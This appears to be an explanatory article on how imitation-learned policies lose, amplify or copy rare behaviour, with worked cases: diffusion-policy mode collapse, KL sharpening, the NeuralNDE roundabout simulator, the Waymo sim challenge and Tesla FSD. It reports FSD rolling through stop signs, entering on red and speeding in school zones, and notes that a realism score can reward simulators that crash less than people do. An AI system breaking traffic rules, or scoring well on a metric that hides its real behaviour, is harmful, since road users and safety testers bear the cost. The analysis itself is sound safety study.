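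*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained on demonstrations of two equally good actions often learn to strongly favor one. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block that starts 180 degrees from its target position, so turning it clockwise or counterclockwise works equally well. Zhang and colleagues trained ten policies from different random seeds, pairing every demonstration with its mirror image in each batch of training data. On average, a policy turned the block in its favored direction in 97.6% of test runs, and eight of the ten never turned it the other way in 50 runs. The favored direction differed from seed to seed.

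The problem was in what the networks had learned. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with an exact formula computed from the demonstrations, the same procedure produced both directions about equally often. They explain that the actions for the two directions look alike once noise is added, so the network tends to learn an average response. At the noise level where the directions should separate, the networks responded only 5.6% as strongly as the exact formula.

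An imitator can therefore lose half of what its demonstrator does even if nobody chose a mode-seeking objective. A mode with 2% of the data would probably disappear even more easily, but an experiment with evenly balanced modes cannot test that. This kind of loss also doesn't favor safe behavior, because if the surviving mode depends on the random seed, it could be the worse one.

Zhang and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to match each action during training with noise that resembles it. On three tasks with two modes each, this made the less common mode 6 to 14.6 times as frequent. They have a good reason to keep alternatives available, since an obstacle may block the favored one. But the method uses no labels, so it could also bring back a lost mode that is harmful.

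Datres and colleagues identified a more general difficulty. Many of these policies are in effect smooth functions from noise to actions, and a smooth function cannot jump from one mode to another. It has to change very steeply between them or produce some actions that lie in between. In the slow truck example, if the function changes ten times as fast as the noise where it crosses from staying in the lane to overtaking, about 1% of its actions would straddle the center line, roughly seven times the human share. To match the human share, it would have to change more than 70 times as fast as the noise. So a model far more capable than a single bell curve can still make the original driver's mistake, though less often.

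High scores on standard robot benchmarks are weak evidence about whether an imitator has kept or lost a rare behavior. Datres and colleagues found little multimodality in common benchmarks, where policies that predict a single action remained competitive. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that diffusion policies and similar models succeed on such benchmarks because they compute actions in several supervised steps with some randomness, not because they capture several modes. A simple two-step policy did about as well.

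### Sharpening makes common behavior more common

Reverse KL has two parts. One is the average of −ln p(a) over the imitator's actions, which is low if the imitator sticks to actions that are common among people. From this, reverse KL subtracts the imitator's entropy, a measure of how varied its behavior is. At full weight, the entropy term stops the imitator from always taking the single most common action, and the optimum is an exact copy. If an engineer multiplies the entropy term by a number T below 1, the optimum becomes

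q(a) proportional to p(a)^(1/T).

T is the temperature, and lowering it is called sharpening. Engineers can also sharpen an imitator after training by applying the same formula to its probabilities. At T = 0.5, the formula squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. With two options, an act that people choose with probability p then has probability p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Share of people who do it | Imitator at temperature 0.5 |
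|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 95% | 99.7% |

Sharpening makes a one-in-1,000 act about 1,000 times rarer, whereas an exact copy would keep it at the original rate. Sharpening also makes any majority behavior more common, whether or not it is good. If 60% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign, the sharpened imitator does so 69% of the time. Useful minority behavior becomes rarer too. If a ball rolls into the road and only 10% of drivers brake in case a child follows it, the sharpened imitator brakes about 1.2% of the time.

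Sharpening suppresses rare acts in ordinary situations but reinforces common reactions to rare situations, because its effect depends on how common an act is in its particular context. Suppose drivers meet a deer on one trip in 10,000, and 95% of them swerve into the oncoming lane. Such swerves happen on fewer than one trip in 10,000, but the imitator chooses its action after the deer has appeared, when most drivers swerve. Sharpening therefore raises the probability of a swerve from 95% to 99.7%.

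The context also includes only what the imitator can observe. In the coin-flip experiments, 66% of participants reported a win, and about 32% of the losers lied. An imitator that learns only from the reports learns that most people report a win, and after sharpening at T = 0.5 it reports one 79% of the time. An imitator that also observes the coin learns that most losers are honest. After the same sharpening, it lies in about 18% of the cases where it loses and reports a win 59% of the time overall. Sharpening therefore increases false reports when the imitator can't observe the coin and reduces them when it can.

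Reverse KL also appears in the reward training of language models, as the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this stage minimizes reverse KL, while the imitation that precedes it minimizes forward KL. If V(a) is the reward for an action and τ is the strength of the penalty, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the optimum as

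new probability proportional to old probability × exp(V(a) / τ).

If a harmful act has an old probability of 0.001 and its reward is 5τ lower than that of the alternatives, its probability falls to about one in 150,000. If its reward is 5τ higher, its probability rises to about 13%. Rarity therefore protects against a harmful act only as long as the reward does not favor it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that such training cannot make the policy collapse, because every action that had some probability before still has some afterward. *SAGE* (2026) starts from essentially the same formula and concludes that training sharpens the common modes and suppresses rare behavior. The two conclusions are compatible, because the probability of a rare action can fall to one in a billion without reaching zero.

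*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the formula describes a target the model may be unable to reach. If it can't and the penalty is weak, training tends to concentrate on a narrow set of rewarded behavior. One reason, according to Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *TMPO*, is that a policy learning from its own attempts is not directly penalized for dropping a mode, because it no longer produces examples of that mode. In their toy experiment, reward training collapsed onto one of several rewarded clusters even with a KL penalty.

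Li and colleagues avoid the collapse with an objective that has the mode-covering property of forward KL. Their target is a distribution in which better-rewarded outcomes are more probable, rather than the original data. Covering every mode is much less dangerous if the target leaves out the harmful ones. But someone then has to write a reward that recognizes harm, and imitation was attractive partly because it avoided that task.

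### Acts missing from the data

The comparison so far has assumed that the demonstrator's probabilities are known. In practice, an engineer has a limited number of recordings. If people do something once in 1,000 decisions, the chance that 1,000 independent recordings of that situation contain no example is

0.999^1000 = 0.368,

or about 37%. Behavior cloning then has no example to copy. The best-scoring policy on those recordings gives the act probability zero, and nothing in the training score shows that anything is missing. It takes about 3,000 recordings to bring the chance of missing the act down to 5%.

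Small samples do not make imitators safer on average, however. The harmful act appears at least twice in 26% of sets of 1,000 recordings, and a policy that fits such a set exactly does it at least twice as often as people do. Averaged over many sets, the rate is exactly one in 1,000. A developer who trains a single imitator has a fair chance of getting one that never does the act and a smaller chance of getting one that does it more often than people do.

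Limited data are a particular problem for reverse KL because it penalizes the imitator for acts people never do, and a finite set of recordings cannot show which acts those are. An act may be absent because nobody would do it or because nobody happened to do it while being recorded. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that no finite sample can settle this without further assumptions, and they suggest also using other knowledge. For example, if engineers already know that experts avoid hitting obstacles, they can add an explicit penalty for hitting them.

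### Worse tails than the expert's

Approximation errors can also make an imitator's worst runs worse than its demonstrator's. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, compared GAIL policies with their experts on five simulated robot tasks. They scored each run by the expert's standard and averaged the scores of the worst 10% of runs, a measure called the conditional value at risk.

By this measure, GAIL did worse than the expert on four of the five tasks. On a simple arm-reaching task, the cost of its worst runs was about twice the expert's. With a simulated humanoid, the expert's worst runs averaged a reward of 4,591, while GAIL's averaged 1,299. GAIL's worst runs were better than the expert's only on the fifth task, which used a two-legged walker.

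The evidence is fairly thin. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst 10% is only five runs. A policy that is worse in general will also have worse bad runs, even if its tail is not unusually heavy. Histograms of 250 runs did show heavier tails for GAIL on two of the tasks, but not on the arm-reaching task.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same GAIL program in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* but did not see such poor results. They were not surprised, because the simulated worlds had no randomness of their own. They then added randomness to them and measured the average result of the worst 30% of runs.

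The results varied by task. In a pole-balancing task, GAIL's average reward was 11% below the expert's, but the average of its worst runs was 63% below. On a one-legged hopping robot, the shortfalls were 11% and 12%. So an imitator that is nearly as good as its expert on average can fall much further short in its worst runs, though it doesn't always.

Closeness on average does not limit rare events, and Lacotte and colleagues proved a similar result for the penalty on the worst runs. They measured the distance δ between imitator and expert by how far probability must be moved to turn one pattern of behavior into the other. The gap in the average penalty over the worst fraction α of runs can be at least δ/α. For the worst 1% of runs, the gap can be 100 times the overall distance.

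Lacotte's and Santara's groups both added a term for the worst runs to the training objective. Lacotte's version aims for worst runs no worse than the expert's, so an imitator of people would still have disasters as often as people do. Santara's method, RAIL, tries to make the worst runs as good as possible, regardless of the expert's. It did better than GAIL on all five tasks and better than the expert on three.

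RAIL is unlikely to get below the human rate of harm, because it has no access to the true cost during training. It uses the discriminator's output instead, which assigns a high cost to runs that look unlike the expert's. This can reduce approximation errors, but it does little to remove a harmful act copied faithfully from the expert, because the copy looks just like the expert's own behavior.

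## A simulated roundabout with the real crash rate

Engineers usually want an imitator of drivers to crash less often than people do, but those who build traffic simulators to test self-driving software want it to crash exactly as often. If the simulated drivers are too careful, the software encounters too few dangerous moves and looks safer than it is.

Matching the human crash rate is hard because crashes are rare. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that American drivers have about one per million miles. The researchers' simulator, NeuralNDE (Neural Naturalistic Driving Environment), reproduces the traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where sensors on light poles record every vehicle. According to Mcity's *World's first realistic simulated driving environment based on 'crash-prone' Michigan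 intersection* (2023), they chose a roundabout because drivers have to negotiate with each other to get through it.

The roundabout has one of the highest crash rates in Michigan. *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, 2023), a dissertation that covers the same project, reports 14 crashes in about 75 days, during which vehicles drove 116,000 km inside the roundabout. That is 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per km, or about one per 8,300 km, roughly 200 times the national average. Most of these drivers also use ordinary roads, so the difference is probably due more to the roundabout than to the drivers.

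### How NeuralNDE works

NeuralNDE moves the traffic forward in steps of 0.4 seconds. At each step:

1. The behavior network takes the positions and headings of all vehicles over the last two seconds. It predicts a bell curve for each vehicle's next position, and the simulator draws a position from each curve.
2. The conflict critic checks whether any two vehicles would overlap in the new positions. If none would, they all move as predicted.
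3. If two vehicles would overlap, the critic lets the crash happen with a certain probability, which depends on whether it is a rear-end, angle or sideswipe crash.
4. Otherwise, the safety mapping network changes the new positions so that the vehicles miss each other.

The behavior network is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A language model uses it to relate the words of a text to each other, and NeuralNDE uses it to relate the vehicles in the roundabout. Yan and colleagues derive its training objective from maximum likelihood, so this part is behavior cloning. For each predicted quantity, the network tries to minimize

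ln σ + (μ − a)² / (2σ²),

where a is the recorded value, μ is the center of the predicted bell curve and σ is its width. The first term favors a narrow curve. The second penalizes a curve whose center is far from the recorded value, and the penalty is larger if the curve is narrow. The best curve is therefore narrow where drivers are predictable and wide where they differ. (In the training details, Yan describes the loss as the average absolute error in position and heading, which also rewards staying close to the recordings.)

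A second loss comes from a discriminator, as in GAIL, that scores several steps of simulated driving at a time. This loss discourages small errors that build up until a car leaves the road.

Yan and colleagues trained the safety mapping network on random arrangements of vehicles, not on human driving data. They computed the correct outputs with a simple physical rule in which overlapping vehicles push each other forward or backward along their own headings, much as if one driver had braked and the other had accelerated. They generated 240,000 arrangements for each of 3,000 rounds of training, or 720 million. They trained the behavior network on seven hours of recorded traffic, which is at most 63,000 frames at 2.5 frames a second.

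### Imitation without the safety network

To find out what each part contributes, Yan ran versions of the simulator with parts removed, each for about 10,000 simulated hours. The table compares the full simulator with a version that has no safety mapping network, without which the conflict critic has no effect. All figures except those in the last row are Hellinger distances from real traffic, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

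| Measure | Without safety mapping | Full NeuralNDE |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Distance between vehicles | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| Distance at which drivers yield | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Speed of the vehicle yielded to | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Mix of crash types | 0.333 | 0.019 |
| Crashes per km (real rate 1.21 × 10⁻⁴) | several orders of magnitude too high | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |

Imitation alone reproduced ordinary driving very well. On the first four measures, SUMO, a widely used simulator based on hand-written rules, scored between 0.148 and 0.189. The version without safety mapping was marginally closer to real traffic than the full simulator, but it crashed far more often than people do. The excess crashes are due to approximation error. Yan lists several other simulators built by imitation whose crash rates are also orders of magnitude above the real one.

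Yan and colleagues say the network's predictions can be inaccurate when a situation becomes dangerous because the training data come overwhelmingly from normal driving. The amount of data supports this explanation. The seven hours of recordings cover about 17,000 road users, but at the measured crash rate, the roundabout has about 0.11 crashes in seven daytime hours. There is roughly a 90% chance that the network trained on no crashes. It would have seen few drivers come close to crashing, though plenty who avoided crashes.

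Human drivers' reliability is also hard to copy. If cars in the roundabout average 25 km/h, a car makes about three million 0.4-second moves per crash. An imitator that makes a mistake bad enough to cause a crash once in 30,000 moves will crash about 100 times as often as people, but mistakes that rare hardly affect the distribution of speeds or distances.

The bell curves may make matters worse because they give some probability to every position, including one already occupied by the car in the next lane. Yan and colleagues also treat the random part of each car's movement as independent of the others', which simplifies the mathematics. Real drivers side by side watch each other, and one makes room if the other drifts over, but in the simulator both cars can drift toward each other in the same step.

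### Where the human crash rate came from

Yan and colleagues obtained the right crash rate by adjusting the conflict critic. They began with the same acceptance probability for every type of crash, ran the simulator and measured its crash rate. They then applied

new acceptance probability = old acceptance probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

and repeated the process until the two rates were close. If the simulator crashed three times as often as people, for example, the next run would accept a third as many of the predicted crashes.

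A second adjustment corrected the mix of crash types. It multiplied the acceptance probability for each type by the ratio of that type's share of real crashes to its share of simulated ones. If sideswipes made up 30% of real crashes and 60% of simulated ones, the critic would accept them half as often. The real shares came from police reports of 520 crashes at the roundabout between 2016 and 2020.

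Over about 15,000 simulated hours, the finished simulator had 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per km, 3% above the measured human rate. The mix of crash types was also very close to the real one. The researchers believe no earlier simulator had managed this. But they had measured the real-world crash rate and tuned the simulator to match it, so the agreement shows that the tuning worked, not that the network had learned how often people crash.

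The uncertainty in the human rate is much larger than 3%. Fourteen crashes are consistent with a true rate of about 0.7 to 2.0 per 10,000 km. If the simulated traffic was as dense as the real traffic, the 15,000 hours contained about 240 crashes, so researchers know the simulator's crash rate far more precisely than the human rate.

Other comparisons are more informative because nobody tuned the simulator to match them. The simulated crashes had a similar distribution of severity to the 520 real ones, of which 498 injured nobody, 22 caused minor injuries and none was serious or fatal. This is a fairly easy test, since cars in a roundabout move slowly and most crashes there will be mild. Near misses are a better test, and NeuralNDE closely matched real traffic in the distances between vehicles less than 10 meters apart and in how soon one vehicle entered a spot that another had just left.

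It is less clear whether the simulated crashes happen for human reasons. If imitation alone produces crashes at 1,000 times the human rate, at most about one in 1,000 of them can be part of that human rate, and the rest are the network's own mistakes. The critic filters crashes only by type, so it cannot separate the two. Most of the crashes it lets through are therefore probably approximation errors that now occur at the human rate. Yan and colleagues show a simulated driver who fails to yield, one who cuts into the next lane and one who runs into a waiting car, each beside a real crash that looks much the same. But these are three selected examples, and the tracks would look similar even if the real driver had crashed while looking at a phone.

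NeuralNDE therefore does not show that behavior cloning alone reproduces the rare harmful driving of people, because that part of its behavior came from crash records. The crash rate is effectively adjustable. Lowering every acceptance probability to zero would make the simulated drivers much safer, perhaps safer than people, without changing the behavior network. Their safety would then depend on a separate component that detects crashes and was not trained to imitate people.

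Later simulators also take their crash rates from records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts with simple driver models designed never to crash, then adds human errors with probabilities calibrated to five years of Michigan crash data. A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), assumes that the crashes caused by an error are proportional to how often drivers make it. If twice as many drivers failed to check a mirror, for example, that error would cause twice as many crashes. The follow-up also warns that even a simulator with realistic driving may have the wrong rate of dangerous events, because they are rare in recordings of normal traffic.

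### How much driving a test needs

A developer without crash records could not reliably tell from a 1,000 km drive whether an imitator crashes more often than people. At the roundabout's crash rate, people average 0.12 crashes per 1,000 km, so they have an 89% chance of driving that far without one. An imitator that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 30% chance.

If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per km, the probability of none in L km is

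e^(−rL).

An imitator with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record over

L = 3.0 / 0.000121 ≈ 25,000 km.

A crash-free test of that length is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the imitator crashes less often than people. At the national average of one crash per million miles, a test would need about three million crash-free miles to show the same thing. Even an imitator that crashed half as often as people would have about a 78% chance of crashing at least once in the 25,000 km, and its developer would then need a longer test to show that it was safer.

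Showing that a simulator matches the human rate takes far more driving. Estimating the rate to within 10%, at the same confidence, requires about 380 crashes, or more than three million km at the roundabout's rate. Only a simulation can practically supply that much driving at one junction. Yan and colleagues simulated 15,000 hours, equivalent to more than three years of traffic there at 12 hours a day.

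Engineers can shorten such tests by making dangerous moves more common. In a method that Yan describes for highway driving, most simulated vehicles behave naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them is much more likely than a person to make a dangerous move. Engineers then weight the results to compensate. If a simulated driver cuts in 1,000 times as often as people do, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Mcity reports that a testing system of this kind, with NeuralNDE as a key component, reduces the miles needed by 99.99%. But the weighting is correct only if engineers know how often people make each dangerous move, which is especially hard to estimate from ordinary recordings.

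### The Waymo challenge and reinforcement learning

The best-known public test of simulated drivers has had trouble with the same rare events. The self-driving company Waymo runs the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Waymo uses those versions to estimate how probable the real continuation was on each of nine aspects of driving, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and position on the road. It then combines the results into one realism score.

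*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that collision is a yes-or-no measure. Suppose a recorded car did not crash, but crashes in four of its 32 simulated futures. The simulation then gives the real outcome a probability of roughly 28/32, or 87.5%. An entry with no crashes would score better on this car, but very badly on a recorded car that did crash. Like forward KL, the collision score is meant to reward matching the human rate.

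In practice, the challenge mostly rewards crashing less. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) notes that collisions count for more than most other aspects, and that the collision score usually rises as the collision rate falls. Many entries in the first challenge had components designed to minimize collisions. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), by the organizers, suggests that either collisions are scarce in the recordings or the measures are limited in some way.

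Both are probably true. Even at the Ann Arbor rate, a car moving at 25 km/h would crash in only about one eight-second clip in 150,000. A perfect copy of its driver would show a crash among 32 simulated futures roughly one time in 5,000. The score can easily detect an entry that crashes far too often, but it can hardly distinguish one that crashes at the human rate from one that never crashes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) assumes that human collisions are close to zero, so that fewer collisions always count as an improvement. This assumption is reasonable as long as simulated drivers crash much more than people, but it would favor a simulator with no crashes over one with a realistic number.

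Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to improve simulated drivers after imitation. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) judges the result mainly by the challenge's realism score. *RLFTSim* (2026) builds the reward from the score itself, using four simulated futures per scene during training.

Such a reward should reduce collisions if the original model has too many, which would correct an approximation error. But it gives the model very little reason to stop at the human rate. With four futures per scene, a model that crashed as often as people do would almost never crash during training. When it did, the recorded car would nearly always have driven on safely, so the crash would lower the reward. A simulator could therefore score higher on realism by eliminating even the rare crashes that human drivers have. Fewer crashes would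 be welcome in a car on a real road, but a developer who tested self-driving software in that simulator would get too favorable a result.

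## Tesla's driving software and the traffic offenses of ordinary drivers

Crashes are rare, but most drivers commit certain traffic offenses. An imitator that did only what most drivers do would avoid most of the crashes people have but still commit these offenses. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is a useful example because Tesla first programmed one such offense by hand and later trained the software on video of people driving. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on highways and city streets, but in privately owned cars the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

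### A rolling stop written in code

In October 2020, Tesla released an update that let some cars roll through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions for doing so. The driver had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be good enough, and the speed limit on every road into the intersection had to be 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

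Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports that the feature was part of an optional "Assertive" mode and appeared to break state laws. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

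Tesla's engineers programmed this feature rather than having the software learn it. They decided that a common human habit was acceptable and wrote rules for when the car could follow it. The recall is therefore not evidence of what an imitator learns from recordings. The code was also stricter than many drivers, since a person can roll through a stop sign at 10 mph or fail to look for cyclists.

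### Training on "five-star" driving

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes, in a passage headed *Cars that learn from humans*, Tesla's switch from written rules to imitating human drivers. The older software identified lane markings, traffic signals and other road users in the camera images, then applied rules, such as stopping at a red light, that engineers had written in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. In December 2022, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff told Musk about a "neural network path planner", which would choose the car's path by learning from recordings of how people had driven in similar situations.

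At first the planner worked alongside the hand-written rules. By April 2023, Musk was riding in a test car with very little rule-based code, and this approach became version 12 of FSD. Fortune (2024) describes version 12 as the first to replace the hand-written commands entirely with a single network that takes in camera images and drives the car. During a livestreamed drive in August 2023, Musk said the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X* quotes him as saying it was "just doing what people do".

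Isaacson asks whether such a car would be only as good as the average driver. Shroff said no, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Labelers graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that met this standard.

Accounts differ on how much video the project had analyzed by early 2023. The book gives 10 million frames, and Greenspun (2023) quotes the passage. Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) and Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* both give 10 million clips, citing an excerpt Isaacson wrote for CNBC.

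At 36 frames a second, the camera rate in Musk's livestream, 10 million frames is about 77 hours of video from one camera, or less than ten hours from all eight cameras on a car. The book also reports that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips. Ten million frames would be at most ten frames per clip, or about a quarter of a second. "Clips" is therefore more plausible, unless Tesla used only a few frames from each.

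### What grading removes and what it leaves

When only selected recordings are copied, the imitator learns from an imaginary driver made up of Tesla drivers' better moments. The labelers graded clips rather than people, so even a habitually reckless driver could contribute a well-handled turn.

How much this helps depends on whether labelers object to the behavior. Suppose a share p of the clips contains some offense. If labelers keep a fraction k of those clips and a fraction m of the others, the offense appears in this share of the training data:

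p × k / (p × k + (1 − p) × m).

The table applies this to three invented cases. In each, labelers keep half of the clips without the offense.

| Offense | Share before grading | Offending clips kept | Share after grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless overtaking | 1% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Rolling stop, labelers don't mind | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Rolling stop, labelers reject most | 85% | 5% | 36% |

Grading works well against visible recklessness, which is uncommon and easy to recognize. It does nothing about an offense that labelers consider normal. Rolling stops appear in so many of the original clips that even if labelers were only a tenth as likely to keep a clip with one as a clip without, more than a third of the clips they keep would still contain one.

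"Five-star" is a passenger's standard, and it probably favors smooth, prompt driving. Few passengers would deduct a star because the driver slowed to 3 mph at an empty intersection instead of stopping. Labelers may also miss dangerous driving that didn't cause a crash. A driver who overtakes before a blind bend and meets no oncoming car can look confident and skilled on video. The car's outward-facing cameras also cannot show that the driver was looking at a phone.

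Strict grading can also remove useful examples. If labelers reject every clip in which a driver drifts out of the lane, they also reject the part where the driver steers back, and the network gets fewer examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The published accounts don't reveal how Tesla's labelers treated such clips.

The team's measure of progress was also likely to miss offenses that ordinary drivers commit. Musk told the engineers to maximize the miles FSD traveled between human interventions, and they displayed the figure on 85-inch screens in their workspace. Drivers take over when the car does something they dislike or fear, so they are unlikely to intervene when it commits an offense that they commit themselves. They may intervene when it is too cautious. During the April 2023 test drive, one of Musk's few interventions was to tap the accelerator because the car was too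 deferential at a four-way stop.

### When most drivers break the rule

The measured share of drivers who stop fully at stop signs varies widely but is usually low. Streetsblog Chicago (2016) reviewed a reader's video of a four-way stop and found that 22 of 61 drivers (about 36%) stopped completely. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a research list, includes a 1986 study by S. J. McKelvie in which 24.1% of drivers stopped fully. McKelvie counted a stop only if it lasted two seconds, which is longer than the law requires. A 1988 study by McKelvie and Schamer found that 15% of drivers complied when no other vehicles were around.

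Tesla's own figure is far lower. During the August 2023 livestream, Musk said that about 5% of people stop completely, and Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team, corrected this to 0.5%. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports it as the share of people who actually stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports it as the share who come to a complete stop at all stop signs, which is a much harder test. If a driver stops fully 60% of the time, the chance of doing so at ten signs in a row is

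0.6^10 = 0.006,

or 0.6%. Elluswamy's figure could therefore be consistent with the others if it describes drivers who never roll through a sign. Taken as the share of individual stops, it would conflict with all of them.

Now consider an imitator at an empty intersection where 85% of drivers roll through and 15% stop. An exact copy also rolls through 85% of the time. If the imitator has to settle on one behavior, a mode-seeking objective such as reverse KL compares the two choices:

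always roll: −ln(0.85) = 0.16 nats

always stop: −ln(0.15) = 1.90 nats.

Rolling has a much lower mismatch, so the imitator rolls every time. Sharpening at a temperature of 0.5 would raise the rate of rolling to 97%. An objective that averages the recorded speeds would also produce a rolling stop. If the drivers who roll do so at 5 mph, the average minimum speed is 4.25 mph.

The offense would become universal only where most drivers commit it. McKelvie found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was nearby but slowed without stopping when the road seemed clear. An imitator that could see the other vehicle would copy this difference, so a test on busy roads could miss the offenses it commits on empty streets.

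It is not publicly known whether Tesla uses a mode-seeking objective, but the livestream suggests that version 12 had picked up the habit of rolling through stop signs. At one intersection, the car slowed for a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. According to Kothari, Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Imitating good drivers had apparently not been enough to make the car stop, and the extra training had not fully worked yet.

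For rolling stops, Tesla could select clips by legality instead of quality. A car records its own speed, and Tesla must have been able to identify full stops to produce the 0.5% figure. If 15% of clips at empty intersections show a full stop, Tesla would have to discard the other 85%. If only 0.5% do, it would have to discard 199 out of every 200, which is wasteful but perhaps practical for a company with nearly two million cars that could supply video. Other offenses are harder to filter. To find cars that entered on red, for example, Tesla would need to know which signal applied to which lane at that moment.

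### Red lights, wrong lanes and school zones

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic offenses by FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. In most of the reports, the car either enters an intersection against a red light or moves into an opposing lane, for example by crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way onto a road despite warning signs.

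By December 3, NHTSA had 62 complaints from the public, up from 44, as well as 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. The agency's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of each alleged crash, showing what the software had perceived, what it had planned to do and what warnings it had given. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that the agency moved the deadline from January 19 to February 23, 2026, after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* explains that these came from keyword searches, which also return many irrelevant records, so 8,313 is not a count of violations. The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

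A newer complaint concerns Tesla's self-driving Robotaxis. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and is based on four reports, three of them from social media and none involving a crash.

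No public evidence shows which of these failures FSD copied from people and which are errors of perception or planning. Drivers often speed up to get through a light that is about to turn red, as 82% admitted in the AAA Foundation's survey, and a system that imitates them could learn to do the same and enter the intersection slightly too late. But some of the Teslas stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection, which looks more like misreading the signal or reacting to one meant for another lane. Some drivers also complained that the car failed to detect the signal correctly or showed the wrong color on its screen.

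Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there. Repeated failures in one place suggest that the software mishandled something about the layout. It could still have been copying human drivers, because drivers at a particular intersection can share a bad habit.

School-zone speeding is just as ambiguous. The car could have copied people who don't slow down, missed the sign, or misjudged whether the limit applied at that hour. It could also have sped by design, because Tesla lets FSD exceed the limit in some circumstances.

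The timelines that NHTSA requested could settle part of the question of why the car ran a red light. If the software detected a green light when the signal was red, the failure began with perception. If it detected red and planned to go anyway, investigators would still need to know how often drivers in the training clips had gone at similar lights. The plan was an approximation error if those drivers almost never went, but it was probably inherited from them if they went about as often as the car does.

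Little of the necessary evidence is public. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for a separate investigation, into crashes in fog, dust and sun glare, were redacted or were requests for redaction. Public information about fatal crashes is also limited. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the public record does not distinguish FSD from Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also cites redactions as a limit on what the public can learn.

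### Whether a car should drive as people do

Teslarati reported in 2023 that US safety officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits such as creeping through stop signs. Tesla has since asked for exemptions in Europe, including permission to exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for regulatory approval there, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and says the network is incompatible with rules written for predictable, rule-based software.

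One argument for this is that other road users expect ordinary driving. A car that keeps to the speed limit on a fast road may surprise the driver behind, who then brakes hard or overtakes. Strict rules can also fail in unusual situations. Shroff showed Musk a road littered with trash cans and fallen traffic cones, where the learned planner crossed lane lines to get around the obstacles. A car that never crossed a line might have stopped and blocked the road.

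To support its request on speed, Tesla examined 708 European driving samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. This is reasonable evidence that the software follows traffic, but not that following traffic is safe. The sample also excludes driving within the limit, so it can't show how often the software speeds. If many cars used the same policy, they would also help set the median speed they follow.

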